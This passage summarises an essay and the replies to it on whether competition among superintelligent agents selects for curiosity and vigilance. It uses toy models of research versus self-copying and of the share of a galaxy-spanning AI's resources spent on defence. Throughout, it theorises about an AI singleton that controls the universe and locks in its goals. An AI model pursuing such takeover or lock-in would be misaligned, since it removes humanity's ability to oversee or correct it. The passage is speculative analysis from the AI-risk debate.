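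If this is right, competition would produce curiosity as well as monitoring, because the winners would value understanding for its own sake. The essay extends the claim to a singleton, which would still have to repair itself, watch for anything new, keep its descendants in check and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. Lumpenspace concedes that the view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a simple goal before selection could act on it.

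Several replies concern whether more intelligence always wins. One commenter pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection should eliminate any thinking whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. If there are eventually no new energy sources to unlock, the universe might fill with what commenters called locusts, agents just clever enough to spread and consume. Another commenter offered ants as an example of success without much intelligence. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people to control the stars, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Others added that intelligence also brings in energy, which is why people control so much more of it than other animals do.

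This disagreement depends on whether research can still find better methods. Suppose two agents copy themselves. The first puts all its energy into copying and grows by 2% per period. The second puts a tenth of its energy into research, so it grows by 1.8%. If the research finds nothing, the first agent is about seven times as large as the second after 1,000 periods. If the research quickly finds a method that raises the growth rate at full effort from 2% to 2.5%, the second agent grows by 2.25% and ends up more than 11 times as large as the first. But once there is nothing more to find, an agent that uses the new method and stops doing research will overtake the second agent.

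Selection favours inquiry only while inquiry is useful. It doesn't favour an agent that values inquiry for its own sake over one that calculates how useful inquiry will be, and after the last useful discovery it works against the agent that values inquiry for its own sake. This weakens lumpenspace's conclusion most for a mature superintelligence. But no agent can be sure that it has made the last useful discovery, and one that stops too early may lose to a rival that kept looking.

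An agent that learns its goal came from an accident of training can still keep that goal, just as people who know why the fear of death evolved still prefer to live. The essay lists some findings that would count against its view, including capable models keeping their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, and narrow agents regularly beating intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments.

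### How large a share

Lasting inquiry might also use only a small share of an agent's resources. The cheesecake eater in *If Anyone Builds It* used one galaxy in a billion for its experiments. If it kept that galaxy at work on new threats forever, information could have perpetual value in the strong sense, even while the other 999,999,999 galaxies all did the same thing as each other. Yudkowsky's worry about a boring future mostly concerns those other galaxies, so he could accept that vigilance never ends and still have that worry.

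The best share of resources to devote to vigilance depends on how much danger it can prevent. In *Until the stars burn out*, a state that a powerful AI tries to preserve has an average chance k of ending each year, so it lasts 1/k − 1 years on average. If k is one in a million, that is 999,999 years. The essay gives a rough guess, with about 50% confidence, that k is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion. The summary of *AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic about stability, and says that institutions could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

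Suppose an agent wants to produce as much as it can before it fails, and spends a share x of its resources on vigilance. If doubling x always halves the yearly risk of failure, the agent's expected total production is proportional to x(1 − x). This is highest when x is one half, so an agent that controlled the whole universe would spend half of it on vigilance.

The best share is much smaller if most of the risk is beyond the agent's control. Suppose that the preventable risk remaining after full effort is a millionth of the risk that nothing can reduce. The best share is then about 0.1%. For the best share to be one galaxy in a billion, that fraction would have to be a billionth of a billionth. The share in Yudkowsky and Soares's story is reasonable for learning to make cheesecake, but it may be far too small for defence.

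Much of that defence would be monitoring rather than research, however. Every galaxy needs its own detectors, because a warning from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. An agent that doubles its territory therefore needs about twice as many detectors. But it has to discover a better way to detect threats only once, and can then send the design everywhere. As the agent expands, the share of its resources spent on research can therefore shrink while the share spent on monitoring stays the same. This would change if rivals invented new tactics faster than news of them could travel, since each region would then need its own researchers.

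The need for research could also return after a long absence. According to *Until the stars burn out*, the yearly risk should be fairly high at first, when the AI is weak and has competitors on Earth, fall as the AI becomes dominant and spreads through space, and rise again when it meets other civilisations. An agent could reasonably close most of its laboratories during the low-risk period if it could reopen them later and kept watching for other civilisations.
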